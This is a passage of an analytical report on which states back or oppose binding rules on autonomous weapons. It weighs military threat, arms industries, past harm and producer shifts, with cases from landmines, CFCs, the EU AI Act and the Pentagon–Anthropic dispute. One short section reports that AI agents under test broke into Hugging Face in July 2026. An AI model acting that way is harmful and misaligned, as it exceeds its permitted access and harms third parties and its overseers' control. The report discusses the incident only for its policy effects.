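| Latvia | Left, December 2025 | No | Abstained on that paragraph |
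| Lithuania | Left, December 2025 | No | Abstained on that paragraph |
| Poland | Left, February 2026 | Yes | Voted for that paragraph, abstained on the whole text |
| Ukraine | Announced suspension, July 2025 | No | Voted yes in 2023, abstained in 2024, recorded no committee vote in 2025 |

Two of the seven (29 per cent) oppose a treaty, compared with 10 of the other 185 states (5 per cent). Threat therefore seems to matter, but five countries with the same enemy have not come out against a treaty. One reason may be that landmines are a familiar weapon that generals wanted to lay along a particular border, and the landmine treaty prevented this. No treaty on autonomous weapons exists yet, so a worried government can vote for vague language without giving anything up.

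Ukraine's position is the hardest to read. It has more use for autonomous weapons than almost any other state. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that an autonomous drone can keep working where the signal fails, make up for a shortage of soldiers and, if it is cheap, be treated as expendable. Ukraine needs all three. Yet wire reports from the November 2026 conference name Russia, the United States and Israel, not Ukraine, as the main opponents of binding rules. This is weak evidence that Ukraine supports such rules, since it has every reason to avoid being seen on Russia's side.

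Threat is also an ambiguous predictor in theory. In the earlier model, a state accepts a rule when r × H, the harm it would avoid, exceeds C, the value of what it gives up. A more dangerous neighbour raises H, but it also raises C, because the state is more likely to need the weapon. Suppose growing danger doubles H from 5 to 10 and C from 2 to 4. If the rule would bind only a tenth of the feared capability, its value to the state falls from −1.5 to −3. If it would bind nine tenths, its value rises from 2.5 to 5. A threat strengthens the answer the state would have given anyway, and that answer depends on whether the enemy would join. With Russia refusing, Estonia's opposition is easy to understand. It might well reverse if Russia accepted inspections, though nobody expects Russia to do so.

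### Counting hits and misses

Two crude rules, tested against the monitor's list of opponents, allow a comparison of the explanations. The industrial rule predicts that the ten largest arms exporters oppose a treaty and all other states do not. The threat rule predicts opposition from any state that has fought a neighbour since 2000 or fears invasion by one.

| Country | Top-ten exporter | Threat from a neighbour | Opposes a treaty | Which rule is right |
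|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Yes | Industry |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| Israel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| India | No | Yes | Yes | Threat |
| Estonia | No | Yes | Yes | Threat |
| Poland | No | Yes | Yes | Threat |
| Ukraine | No | Yes | No | Industry |

Threat correctly predicts the positions of five of the eight countries, and industry correctly predicts four. Only two countries are predicted correctly by both, leaving three that only threat predicts and two that only industry does. Counting China as an opponent, as its practice suggests, raises the scores to six and five.

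These scores make both rules look better than they are. Six of the eight countries oppose a treaty, so guessing "opposes" every time would get six right. The eight are also the cases that people argue about, and most of them are in dangerous regions. If we add five states that also face a hostile neighbour (Norway, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Pakistan), the industrial rule gets all five right and the threat rule gets none. Across all 13 countries, the industrial rule gets nine right and the threat rule gets five.

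Predicting from threats catches opponents that predicting from industry misses, but it also raises many false alarms. The industrial rule raises fewer, partly because it predicts that most countries will not object, and most don't, whatever their reasons. Threats are more useful for forecasting which small countries might join the opponents. Neither rule predicts a randomly chosen government's vote much better than guessing yes.

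Doctrine cannot be turned into a rule like these, because someone has to read the documents and judge what they imply. The comparison can also be circular, since the ministry that writes the doctrine often drafts the negotiating instructions, and agreement between the two may show only that one office wrote both. This problem does not apply to the American directive, which came first. Doctrine and self-image are best at predicting the form that opposition takes. The industrial rule treats the United States and Russia alike, so it cannot explain why the United States offers voluntary guidelines while Russia contests the agenda.

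### When a threat creates the industry

Some countries face threats and also have strong industries, and for several of them the threat came first. Israel expanded its arms production after France, then its main supplier, imposed an embargo in 1967. South Korea began building a defence industry in the early 1970s, when the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions in the country and Seoul worried that the other would follow. Since 2022 Ukraine has gone from buying most of its small drones abroad to making millions a year.

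Fear of Russia first led Poland to decide to leave the landmine treaty. Then, late in 2025, before the withdrawal had taken effect, the government announced plans to make anti-personnel mines again. A researcher who looks at Poland in ten years may find a mine industry and a government hostile to mine bans, and wrongly conclude that the industry explains the government's position.

When a country builds up its industry in response to a threat, the threat affects its position partly through that industry, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two has the larger effect. A statistical model that holds industry constant would remove part of the influence of threat. Once the factories exist, they also give the government reasons to resist limits, and those reasons can remain after the danger has passed.

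Even Estonia may have an industrial interest as well as a security threat. The Estonian company Milrem Robotics makes unmanned ground vehicles that have been used in Ukraine, and Poland's WB Group makes a loitering munition called Warmate. Both companies are small by the standards of arms exporters, but a treaty could cover the kind of product they make. Latvia and Lithuania also have drone makers, but neither country is on the list of opponents.

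Comparing the ten largest exporters gives a rough way to separate the effect of threats from that of industry. Four of them have a hostile neighbour by the rule above (Russia, China, Israel and South Korea), and three of those four oppose a treaty. Of the six without one (the United States, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and Spain), two oppose a treaty. This pattern is consistent with the Baltic evidence, but it could vanish if one country in each group changed its position.

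The two exceptions, the United States and the United Kingdom, have no hostile neighbours, but they plan to fight far from home, often to defend allies that do have them. Since 2014, American doctrine has aimed to keep a technological lead over China and Russia. The relevant threat for Washington is to Taiwan or the Baltic states, which a rule based only on a state's own borders leaves out.

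## Do countries that have suffered weapons harm or technological disasters want stricter rules?

In the earlier model, past harm from weapons or technology should raise H, the harm a state fears from a weapon in other hands, and make strict rules more attractive. The size of this effect probably depends on how closely the past harm resembles what the rule would cover. Colombia has suffered from guns and might want rules on guns. Japan suffered atomic bombing, which could make it strict about other weapons too. Belarus received heavy fallout from the civilian reactor at Chernobyl and might be wary of any dangerous technology.

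### Gun violence and gun rules

The best data on whether harm shapes a government's position concern small arms, meaning rifles, pistols and machine guns. For *Toward Internationally Regulated Goods* (2010), Efrat interviewed officials from 118 countries, mostly in New York in mid-2006, during or just after a UN conference on small arms. Efrat asked whether UN rules should cover the legal gun trade as well as the illegal one, whether they should be legally binding, and whether they needed stronger enforcement than voluntary reports. Efrat then scored each government from 0 (favors weak rules) to 5 (favors strict rules).

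Efrat's theory resembles Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's but adds that some governments care about harm in other countries and some own arms exporters. Efrat measured harm at home by the homicide rate and the number of refugees who had fled the country, and measured concern for other countries by the share of foreign aid that went to humanitarian relief. The table gives the estimated change in the probability that a government scores 5, other things being equal.

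| Change in the country | Change in probability of scoring 5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide rate rises from France's to Brazil's | +0.36 | 0.06 to 0.61 |
| Refugees rise from none to Liberia's number | +0.26 | −0.01 to 0.48 |
| Income per head falls from Switzerland's to Mali's | +0.45 | 0.12 to 0.70 |
| Humanitarian share of aid rises from none to Norway's | +0.41 | 0.04 to 0.63 |
| Full autocracy becomes full democracy | +0.52 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
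| Country gains a state-owned gun exporter | −0.29 | −0.45 to −0.09 |

Countries that have suffered harm at home do tend to support strict rules, and the effect is about as large as that of a state-owned arms industry. Private gun exporters had no statistically detectable effect. A plausible explanation for the income result is that poor states cannot police guns at their own borders and so want the exporting countries to do it.

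The evidence on harm is less solid than the evidence on industry. When Efrat asked about a system for making gun transfers public, neither measure of harm had a significant effect, while state ownership had its strongest effect. Homicide figures existed for only 94 of the countries and covered all killings, not just shootings. Most scores rest on one official's answers. As a check, Efrat compared the scores with states' ratification of a binding UN protocol on firearms and found a weak positive correlation (0.24).

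### Does suffering from guns carry over to autonomous weapons?

Human Rights Watch (2019) listed 29 governments that had called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The list includes 15 of Latin America's 20 countries, but only four of the more than 40 in sub-Saharan Africa (Djibouti, Ghana, Uganda and Zimbabwe). Efrat found that both regions suffered badly from guns and strongly supported rules on them, so gun violence alone cannot explain the difference.

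Understaffing probably explains some of the gap. *Strained missions*, a study based on interviews with diplomats, found that many small states in the Global South struggle to take part in the Geneva talks. The list of individual countries also omits the African Group's joint statement of April 2018, which called for a ban.

Some countries also took opposite positions on small arms and autonomous weapons. Egypt's reversal fits the industrial theory well. It had a state-owned gun exporter and scored 1 on small arms, but it wanted to ban autonomous weapons, which it did not sell. Japan scored 5 on small arms but opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such reversals should be rare if a general dislike of weapons drove positions.

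### What affected states achieved in earlier treaties

The governments that suffered most from guns did not get the rules they wanted. The UN's 2001 Programme of Action is not binding, does not cover ammunition and does not forbid sales to rebel groups. Efrat blames the consensus rule but mainly those governments' lack of power. African governments could not offer or threaten anything that would sway the United States or China. On narcotics, by contrast, the United States wanted strict rules and could tie them to aid and trade. Harm may therefore predict the rules a government asks for much better than the rules it gets.

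In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, moving it to the General Assembly allowed it to pass by 154 votes to 3. The treaty is binding and covers small arms. The Assembly's current resolution on the illicit gun trade is a much poorer test of what affected states want, because even governments that score 0 or 1 on Efrat's scale accept action against illegal sales. Japan, Colombia and South Africa sponsored it in October 2026, and it passed in committee by 178 to 1, with only the United States against, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026).

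Affected states took part in the landmine and cluster munition treaties but mostly did not lead them. *Norm-making and the Global South* (Bode, 2019) notes that scholars credit the treaties to small Western countries working with campaign groups. Cambodia, Mozambique and Angola signed the landmine treaty in 1997. Laos, which American aircraft heavily bombed with cluster munitions in the 1960s and 1970s, hosted the first meeting of the cluster munition treaty's members in 2010. These states had practical as well as moral reasons to join, because both treaties ask richer members to help clear land and care for survivors. Autonomous weapons would leave no minefields to clear, so a treaty on them could not attract affected states in the same way.

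Some affected states did not join. Serbia, which NATO had hit with cluster bombs in 1999, hosted a conference of affected countries in 2007 but then declined to sign the treaty banning the weapons. Vietnam has joined neither treaty, despite the millions of unexploded munitions on its land. The armies of both countries wanted to keep the option of using these weapons.

Global South states cast 98 of the 122 votes in favour of the nuclear ban treaty in 2017, by Bode's count. The campaign's early leaders included Mexico, Costa Rica and South Africa, none of which had suffered a nuclear attack or test. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other powers had tested nuclear bombs, joined the treaty and have since led its members' work on helping victims.

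### Pakistan and the drone strikes

Remotely piloted drones are the closest thing to autonomous weapons that has killed many people. American drone strikes in Pakistan began in 2004, and *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons* (2013), an Agence France-Presse report in The Express Tribune, put the dead at up to 3,587, including as many as 884 civilians. On 30 May 2013, the UN Human Rights Council held the first UN debate on autonomous weapons. Pakistan's delegate, Mariam Aftab, asked governments to consider a complete ban and said experience with drones showed that "once such weapons are in use, it is impossible to stop them". CASS, a Pakistani think tank, says no country had called for a ban before.

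Bode, who attended two sessions of the expert group, also attributes Pakistan's early interest partly to the strikes. At the time, most Global South delegations thought of autonomous weapons as science fiction. Pakistan's ambassador Zamir Akram made the same connection, raising armed drones and autonomous weapons in one speech to the UN First Committee, according to Dawn.

Drone harm does not fully explain Pakistan's position, though. Pakistan kept supporting a binding ban after American strikes there stopped in 2018, as an opinion piece in The News International noted. It has also refused to join the landmine treaty, although mines kill and injure its people every year. For years it used the consensus rule to block talks on ending the production of material for nuclear bombs, and Akram was its ambassador in Geneva for much of that time. India had more of that material, so a freeze would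 have locked in its lead. A ban on autonomous weapons would stop India from building a lead in those. Rivalry with India therefore explains Pakistan's stance on all three weapons, while the harm its people have suffered explains only its stance on autonomous weapons. The strikes better explain why Pakistan spoke first and in such strong terms.

The evidence from other countries hit by drones is mixed. By 2019 foreign armed drones had struck at least eight places: Afghanistan, Gaza, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan, Somalia, Syria and Yemen. Three of the eight governments (38 per cent) were on Human Rights Watch's list of ban supporters, compared with 26 of the other 187 (14 per cent). A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. A government's reaction to harm seems to depend on who causes it, since several of the five governments not on the list, such as Afghanistan's and Somalia's,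 had welcomed strikes on their own enemies.

A country at war may also want the weapon for itself. Arms Control Association's *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls* argues that states close to conflict zones tend not to see autonomous weapons as fundamentally dangerous, citing Turkey as an example. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes drones cutting off heat to some 80,000 homes and businesses in Ukraine and killing at least 19 people in Sudan over one weekend. Both countries' armies also fly armed drones. Such suffering may not produce new supporters of a treaty, at least until the wars end.

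### Japan

Japan is the hardest case for the idea that countries harmed by weapons want stricter rules. Its foreign ministry still described it as the only country to have suffered atomic bombing in war when the UN General Assembly adopted Japan's yearly resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons in December 2026, by 148 votes to 6. But Japan has stayed out of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty because it relies on American nuclear weapons for protection, even though survivors of the bombings have campaigned for it to join.

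Japan has been stricter on other weapons than on autonomous ones. It joined the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and in 2006 it wanted binding commitments on guns. On autonomous weapons, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules" in its *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (2024). The proposed rules were not especially weak, since they followed the two-tier approach and would forbid lethal systems that work completely without human involvement. In its September 2026 *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko* (2026), the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament still sought rules "that can command consensus", which gives Russia and the United States a veto.

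Japan's willingness to ban a weapon by treaty probably depends on the weapon's value to its defence. Japan could manage without landmines and cluster bombs by the time it gave them up, but it expects to need autonomous functions in its weapons. The 2024 paper says that weapons with some autonomous functions save manpower and bring significant security benefits, which matters to a country with a shrinking population and China as a neighbour. *International Regulation of “Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems” (LAWS)*, a study of Japanese policy, reports concern that regulation could hinder the development of AI for national defence. Japan even abstained on a UN resolution to keep human control of nuclear weapon systems, citing the balance between AI's opportunities and its risks, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

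### Austria

In 2018, by contrast, Austria became the first Western democracy to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to Phillips (2025) in *Ethical discourses on autonomous weapon systems*. It introduced the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2023 and hosted a large conference in Vienna in April 2024, whose summary 40 states had endorsed by the end of that year. In *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kmentt (2025) bases Austria's case on human dignity, the laws of war and the danger of an arms race, and does not mention drone strikes or other attacks on Austrians.

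Austria's record in disarmament diplomacy explains more. Austrian diplomats wrote the first draft of the landmine treaty, and Austria belonged to the small group that steered the cluster munition talks. Kmentt, who directs disarmament policy at the foreign ministry, was one of the main organisers of the campaign that led to the nuclear ban. The ministry has the people, the contacts and a method it has used before. It holds conferences on the harm a weapon does to people, gathers signatures and then moves to negotiations. On guns, an official told Efrat that the government had overridden Austrian arms makers' concerns about regulation. Austria scored 5.

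The same is true of other leading supporters. Seven states asked for a draft protocol in 2027, and all except Panama had led an earlier weapons ban. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand helped lead the cluster munition talks. Belgium was the first country to outlaw both landmines and cluster munitions at home, and Brazil co-sponsored the resolution that opened the nuclear ban negotiations.

A record of this kind is not enough to make a country lead on autonomous weapons. Canada launched the landmine treaty and Norway the cluster munition treaty, but Bode observed in 2019 that neither was leading on this issue. Both belong to NATO, as Belgium does, while Austria is neutral and has no nuclear-armed ally to offend. Neutrality probably made Austria's role possible, and its diplomats' experience explains why Austria took on that role when other neutral countries did less.

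Kmentt lists the 16 sponsors of the 2024 resolution, and both of Efrat's motives are visible among them. Seven are rich countries with little recent weapons harm at home (Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta, New Zealand and Switzerland). Six are in Latin America, the Caribbean or Africa, the regions where guns do the most damage. The other three are Kiribati, the Philippines and Sri Lanka, which had a long civil war.

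### Chernobyl and other civilian disasters

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish instruments picked up the fallout two days later. On 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two binding conventions. One requires a state to report an accident quickly if the radiation could endanger another country. The other sets out how states ask for and give help.

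Negotiators worked fast partly because they could build on voluntary guidelines on reporting and assistance, which the IAEA had written after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. Experts turned these into treaty drafts in under a month. The conventions also did not require any government to change or close a reactor, and the Soviet Union itself had called for an early-warning system in May.

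The two conventions adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster left out the more expensive obligations. They did not set safety standards for reactors, allow inspections or make the polluting state pay compensation, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons stayed voluntary. A convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994, with reviews by other members but no penalties. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Switzerland, not Japan, proposed a binding amendment on reactor design. The United States and Russia were among those that resisted it, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

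Civilian disasters have not made governments stricter about weapons either. Belarus, which Chernobyl contaminated heavily, voted against the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. It also opened its own nuclear power plant in 2020. India voted against the 2023 resolution, although a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of Indians in 1984. The memory of Bhopal did influence a 2010 law that let operators of nuclear plants seek compensation from their suppliers.

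If anything, countries that have suffered technological disasters are more likely to oppose stricter rules. Belarus, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all suffered a serious nuclear or chemical accident or its fallout, and all six are on the monitor's list of 12 opponents. The most likely reason is that big accidents happen mostly in countries with big industries or in neighbouring countries.

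### The AI break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

There is no good evidence so far that the break-in changed any government's international position. The talks on autonomous weapons were an early test, and in November the United States, where OpenAI is based, opposed binding rules there as before. Deen's article on the Review Conference attributes the renewed demand for a treaty to drones in current wars and does not mention the break-in. These talks are a weak test, because the agents were not weapons and a government more worried about AI might show it in other talks first.

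The break-in was also less of a diplomatic matter than Chernobyl. It killed nobody, and both companies are based in the United States, so no foreign government faced pressure from an injured public. Nearly five months later, governments had agreed on nothing like the 1986 conventions. They do have a common format for reporting AI incidents, similar to the guidelines that preceded those conventions. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published it in 2025, and governments may use or ignore it.

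## What makes a producer country change sides?

Most large producers have held the same position on autonomous weapons since the talks began, so evidence on how producers change position has to come mainly from other products. Producer states came to support bans on landmines, ozone-destroying chemicals and blinding lasers. France, Germany and Italy moved in the opposite direction in 2023, when they resisted binding rules on AI models. In each case, the order of events is the best clue to whether a change in industry led to the change in position.

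### Landmines in Italy and Belgium

Italy's three mine makers, Valsella, Misar and Tecnovar, started up between 1969 and 1977 and grew with the help of loose export rules, bank support and public money, according to Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*. Until 1992 Italy was one of the world's leading producers, along with China and the former Soviet Union, as Deseret News' *Destroying land mines is daunting task in Italy* (2000) reported. Human Rights Watch's *Europe/Central Asia*, a country-by-country survey from 1999, lists the known exports by year and buyer. Added up by period, they look like this:

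| Years | Known exports (millions of 1998 US dollars) | Of which to Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–81 | 18 | 10 |
| 1982–83 | 97 | 95 |
| 1984–86 | 21 | 14 |
| 1987–94 | 12 | 0 |

Iraq, which fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, took about four fifths of the listed Italian mine exports. It disappears from the list after 1986, and a single Saudi order in 1992 accounts for most of what remains. The list has gaps, and it leaves out mines made abroad under Italian licences and those bought by Italy's own army, but the drop is probably too steep for missing entries to explain. It also fits a wider decline. In *Italy*, a thesis on the country's arms trade, Macintosh (1989) found that business for Italian defence firms fell sharply in the late 1980s and that industrialists began to look at converting to other work.

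The companies were therefore short of customers well before the government acted. It stopped authorising exports in November 1993, but this became public only in a Senate debate the following August. On 2 August 1994 it declared a moratorium on production and export. That month the Senate also called for an end to production and for support for workers at the affected plants. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Campaigns to Ban Anti-Personnel Mines* (1994) reported that the trade unions at Valsella had backed the campaign for a ban, and that Fiat seemed to be distancing itself by selling its Valsella shares to another company that it half owned.

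By 1995 less than 7 per cent of Valsella's sales were military. It lost 16 billion lire (about $10 million) over the next two years, looked for new military orders with little success, and converted to civilian engineering. *Il made in Italy si riconverte* (Faccinetto 1999) describes the industry's conversion as difficult throughout. Italy made its landmine ban permanent by law in October 1997 and signed the Mine Ban Treaty that December. Tecnovar closed in 1998.

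The dates are well documented, but the claim that weak sales made the ban politically possible is an inference. It is a strong one, because the unions and the main industrial shareholder had stopped defending the product before the law passed. Even so, the government's moratorium damaged a company that was still trying to sell weapons.

Belgium is a cleaner case because its main producer had stopped making mines before the government acted. Mines made by Poudreries Réunies de Belgique (PRB) later turned up in Angola, Iraq, Rwanda and Somalia. The company went bankrupt in 1989, according to the Belgian chapter of Human Rights Watch's *Europe/Central Asia*. The Belgian page of Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* dates the bankruptcy to 1993, probably because that is when the trustees closed the case, but it also reports that production had ended by 1990. The Belgian campaign against mines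 did not form until 1993. The government halted exports that June, and in March 1995 parliament passed the world's first national ban.

Belgium had no manufacturer left to object, so the opposition came from the defence minister, who warned that a total ban on antipersonnel mines would isolate the country within NATO. This did not persuade parliament, partly because Belgian forces had supposedly last used the mines in Korea in 1951. In June 1997 Belgium hosted the conference at which states accepted Austria's draft as the basis for the treaty.

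Austria still had a company that made Claymore-type mines, which spray fragments in one direction, and exported them to NATO countries. The Austrian army worried that a national ban would cover these and antitank mines. Once the law's drafters had dealt with both concerns, the defence minister fully supported the ban. The treaty likewise allows Claymores that a soldier sets off deliberately. Another Austrian firm, Schiebel, sold 40,000 mine detectors to the US Army in the 1990s, so parts of Austrian industry stood to gain from mine clearance.

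These cases are weak evidence that a treaty can persuade a country with a thriving industry to change sides. Italy's mine makers had lost their main customer, Belgium's had gone bankrupt, and Austria's law did not ban the profitable product. China and Russia, the successors to the other two leading producers, never joined the mine ban treaty.

### DuPont and the ozone treaty

The United States turned against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, while they were still selling well. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. DuPont, the largest maker, with about a quarter of world production, promised to stop making them if the science proved harm, but fought regulation in the meantime. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans despite DuPont's opposition.

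DuPont had begun looking for CFC substitutes and found some that would work but would cost several times as much. It largely stopped the search around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. No customer would pay more for a substitute while CFCs stayed legal and cheap, so DuPont's interest in replacing them depended on whether it expected regulation.

An environmental group sued the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs, and the resulting timetable required the agency to decide on new domestic rules in 1987. In May 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. American producers now faced possible domestic rules that would not bind their European and Japanese competitors. In September 1986 an alliance of American producers and users endorsed international limits on the growth of CFCs, and DuPont followed within days. The company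 said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

Late in 1986 the US government proposed a freeze on CFCs followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. The interior secretary and other officials tried to weaken this position in the spring of 1987, but President Reagan approved a strong one in June. In September, governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production and consumption by the end of the century.

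DuPont's shift in 1986 to supporting international limits on CFCs removed the strongest domestic opponent of a treaty, but scientists and officials, to whom Haas gives most of the credit, set the level of American ambition. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont backed controls because it expected to profit from the replacements. The dates support a more modest version of this argument. DuPont had no commercial substitute ready for the main uses in 1986, and it had asked for limits on growth, while the US government asked for something close to a phase-out. As late as March 1988, DuPont told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

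European governments were slower than the United States to change position on CFCs, although their industry was similar. In 1980 the European Community had frozen production capacity and required a 30 per cent cut in the use of CFCs in spray cans. Its factories had so much spare capacity that output could still grow under the freeze. In the talks before 1987, the Americans proposed a ban on CFCs in spray cans and the Europeans proposed a cap on capacity, the measures each had already adopted at home. Producers such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France exported a large share of their output, faced no lawsuit or deadline at home, and had done less work on substitutes. They also suspected that DuPont had secretly developed a substitute. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, complained in *Ozone Diplomacy* that company executives sat on some European delegations.

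European governments changed position on CFCs before their companies were ready. West Germany, under pressure from its parliament and public, pushed for deep cuts. In January 1987 the presidency of the Community's Council passed from Britain, which had backed ICI, to Belgium, which had much less at stake. Britain changed sides in 1988, and in March 1989 the Community's ministers agreed to phase out CFCs by the end of the century.

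DuPont accepted international limits on CFCs because the alternative was national regulation that would hurt it more. A similar threat of domestic regulation is hard to create for weapons. Drone makers in the United States, Russia and Israel don't face one because their main customer, the government, is also their regulator.

### Blinding lasers and early bombers

Countries producing blinding lasers accepted a ban in 1995 even though they had weapons to give up. Sweden and Switzerland had proposed a ban in 1986, but most governments then considered such weapons science fiction. By early 1995 two types were on the market, one of them Chinese, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could blind soldiers. Human Rights Watch and groups working with blind people lobbied for a ban. The US defence secretary, William Perry, announced that year that the United States would not use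 lasers intended to blind. The Pentagon cancelled the army's weapon in early October, days before the CCW parties adopted the ban by consensus.

The protocol on blinding lasers prohibits only those specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unaided eyes. It allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or disable sensors, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. Armies valued these permitted uses much more, so the producers gave up very little, and no large company depended on the banned product. The sequence of events suggests that the Pentagon changed its position because it judged the weapon not worth the embarrassment, though officials' motives are harder to document than their announcements.

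Autonomous weapons are the opposite of the laser case if armies are right about their value. A ban on drones that choose their own targets would take away weapons that the United States, China and Russia all expect to rely on. China's proposed ban on weapons that nobody can stop is closer to the laser precedent, because it would be easy to adopt and would change little.

A government can also switch sides because its rivals have pulled ahead. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping bombs from balloons, but Britain refused to ratify it. By 1907 Britain wanted to renew the ban because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. France, Germany and Italy, which had made more progress in aviation, opposed renewal. Britain's arms industry had not shrunk in those eight years, but other countries might now outdo it in the new technology. This fits Maurer's view that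 governments use arms control to protect their advantages.

### Europe's AI companies and the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how a young industry can pull governments away from binding rules. The first draft, from April 2021, regulated AI mainly by use, such as hiring or policing. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models used to build chatbots and other products. Later that month, more than 150 executives warned in an open letter that the Parliament's version would damage European competitiveness.

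By October negotiators for the Parliament and the member states were moving towards a tiered system, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. On 30 October the economy ministers of France, Germany and Italy met in Rome to discuss cooperation on AI. On 10 November their representatives objected to any binding rules for foundation models, and talks among the member states in the Council broke down. A joint paper from the three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first.

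Two companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, stood to gain. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, had raised €105 million within weeks. Its adviser and shareholder Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, had helped organise the executives' letter and warned that the Act could kill Mistral. Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, announced funding of about $500 million on 6 November, four days before the talks broke down, and the German economy minister publicly welcomed the investment. Executives at both companies argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying models, which is close to what the three governments proposed.

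The companies' lobbying, their access to ministers and the governments' paper are all documented, but it is an inference that the lobbying caused the paper. American technology companies lobbied on the same points, and the French and German governments already wanted domestic AI companies for reasons of their own. Italy signed despite having no developer of similar prominence, which suggests that hopes for a future industry or solidarity with its partners also mattered. The timing still supports the view that the companies influenced France and Germany, because in 2022 both governments had been willing to let the Commission extend some duties to general-purpose AI.

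France, Germany and Italy failed to keep general-purpose models out of the EU's AI Act. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The three had about 47 per cent but needed one more country. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on binding transparency duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also carry out safety testing and report serious incidents. All member states approved the text in February 2024, and the duties applied from August 2025.

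The three resisting states won some concessions. Few if any European models crossed the threshold at the time, developers of open models below it got exemptions, and companies can show compliance by following a code of practice. Mistral and Aleph Alpha both signed the code in 2025. France accepted rules that put little burden on its own producers, as it did with the Geneva text on autonomous weapons. If the Council had decided by consensus, as the CCW does, any one of the three could have held out for codes of conduct alone.

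### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Companies can also want limits that their government rejects. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had a contract with the Pentagon from July 2025. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It considered current models too unreliable for such weapons.

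On 27 February 2026 the talks collapsed. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would treat the company as a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement of its own. Its head of national security said that models reached only through the cloud could not be built into weapons, because autonomous systems must run their software on board. Hiebert points out that the dispute also helped start-ups that want to put AI directly into weapons.

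Anthropic's case goes against the simplest industrial theory, that governments defend what their companies want. The company asked for a limit on its own product, the US government punished it, and the American position in Geneva did not soften. A supplier has little leverage when the government is the customer and a competitor will take the contract. Anthropic was in something like DuPont's position in 1986, facing a restriction that it would bear alone unless rules bound its rivals too, but DuPont could ask for such rules from a government that was already planning them.

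The dispute's implications for the industry as a whole are less clear. OpenAI also claimed to have kept its models out of autonomous weapons, so the two companies may have disagreed more about who enforces the limit than about the limit itself. Neither company's main business is weapons, and manufacturers that depend on military orders would probably behave differently.

### Does public opinion explain the changes?

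Voters could be the real cause of the change in some of these cases, with industry only affecting how hard a government resists them. In Austria the Red Cross collected 120,000 signatures for the mine ban, and in Belgium campaigners had built public support before parliament acted. These campaigns on behalf of victims mattered, but they met little resistance because the Austrian army had already destroyed its outdated mines and Belgium had no producer left. A better test is whether public opinion on autonomous weapons differs between countries in the way government positions do.

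*Beyond Killer Robots* makes it possible to compare four European producers. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country, the lowest score went to a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

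| Country | Fully autonomous lethal system is appropriate | Machines should never decide on life and death | Government opposes a treaty (monitor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 6.13 | Yes |
| Germany | 4.15 | 6.17 | No |
| France | 4.42 | 6.12 | No |
| Italy | 4.65 | 6.14 | No |

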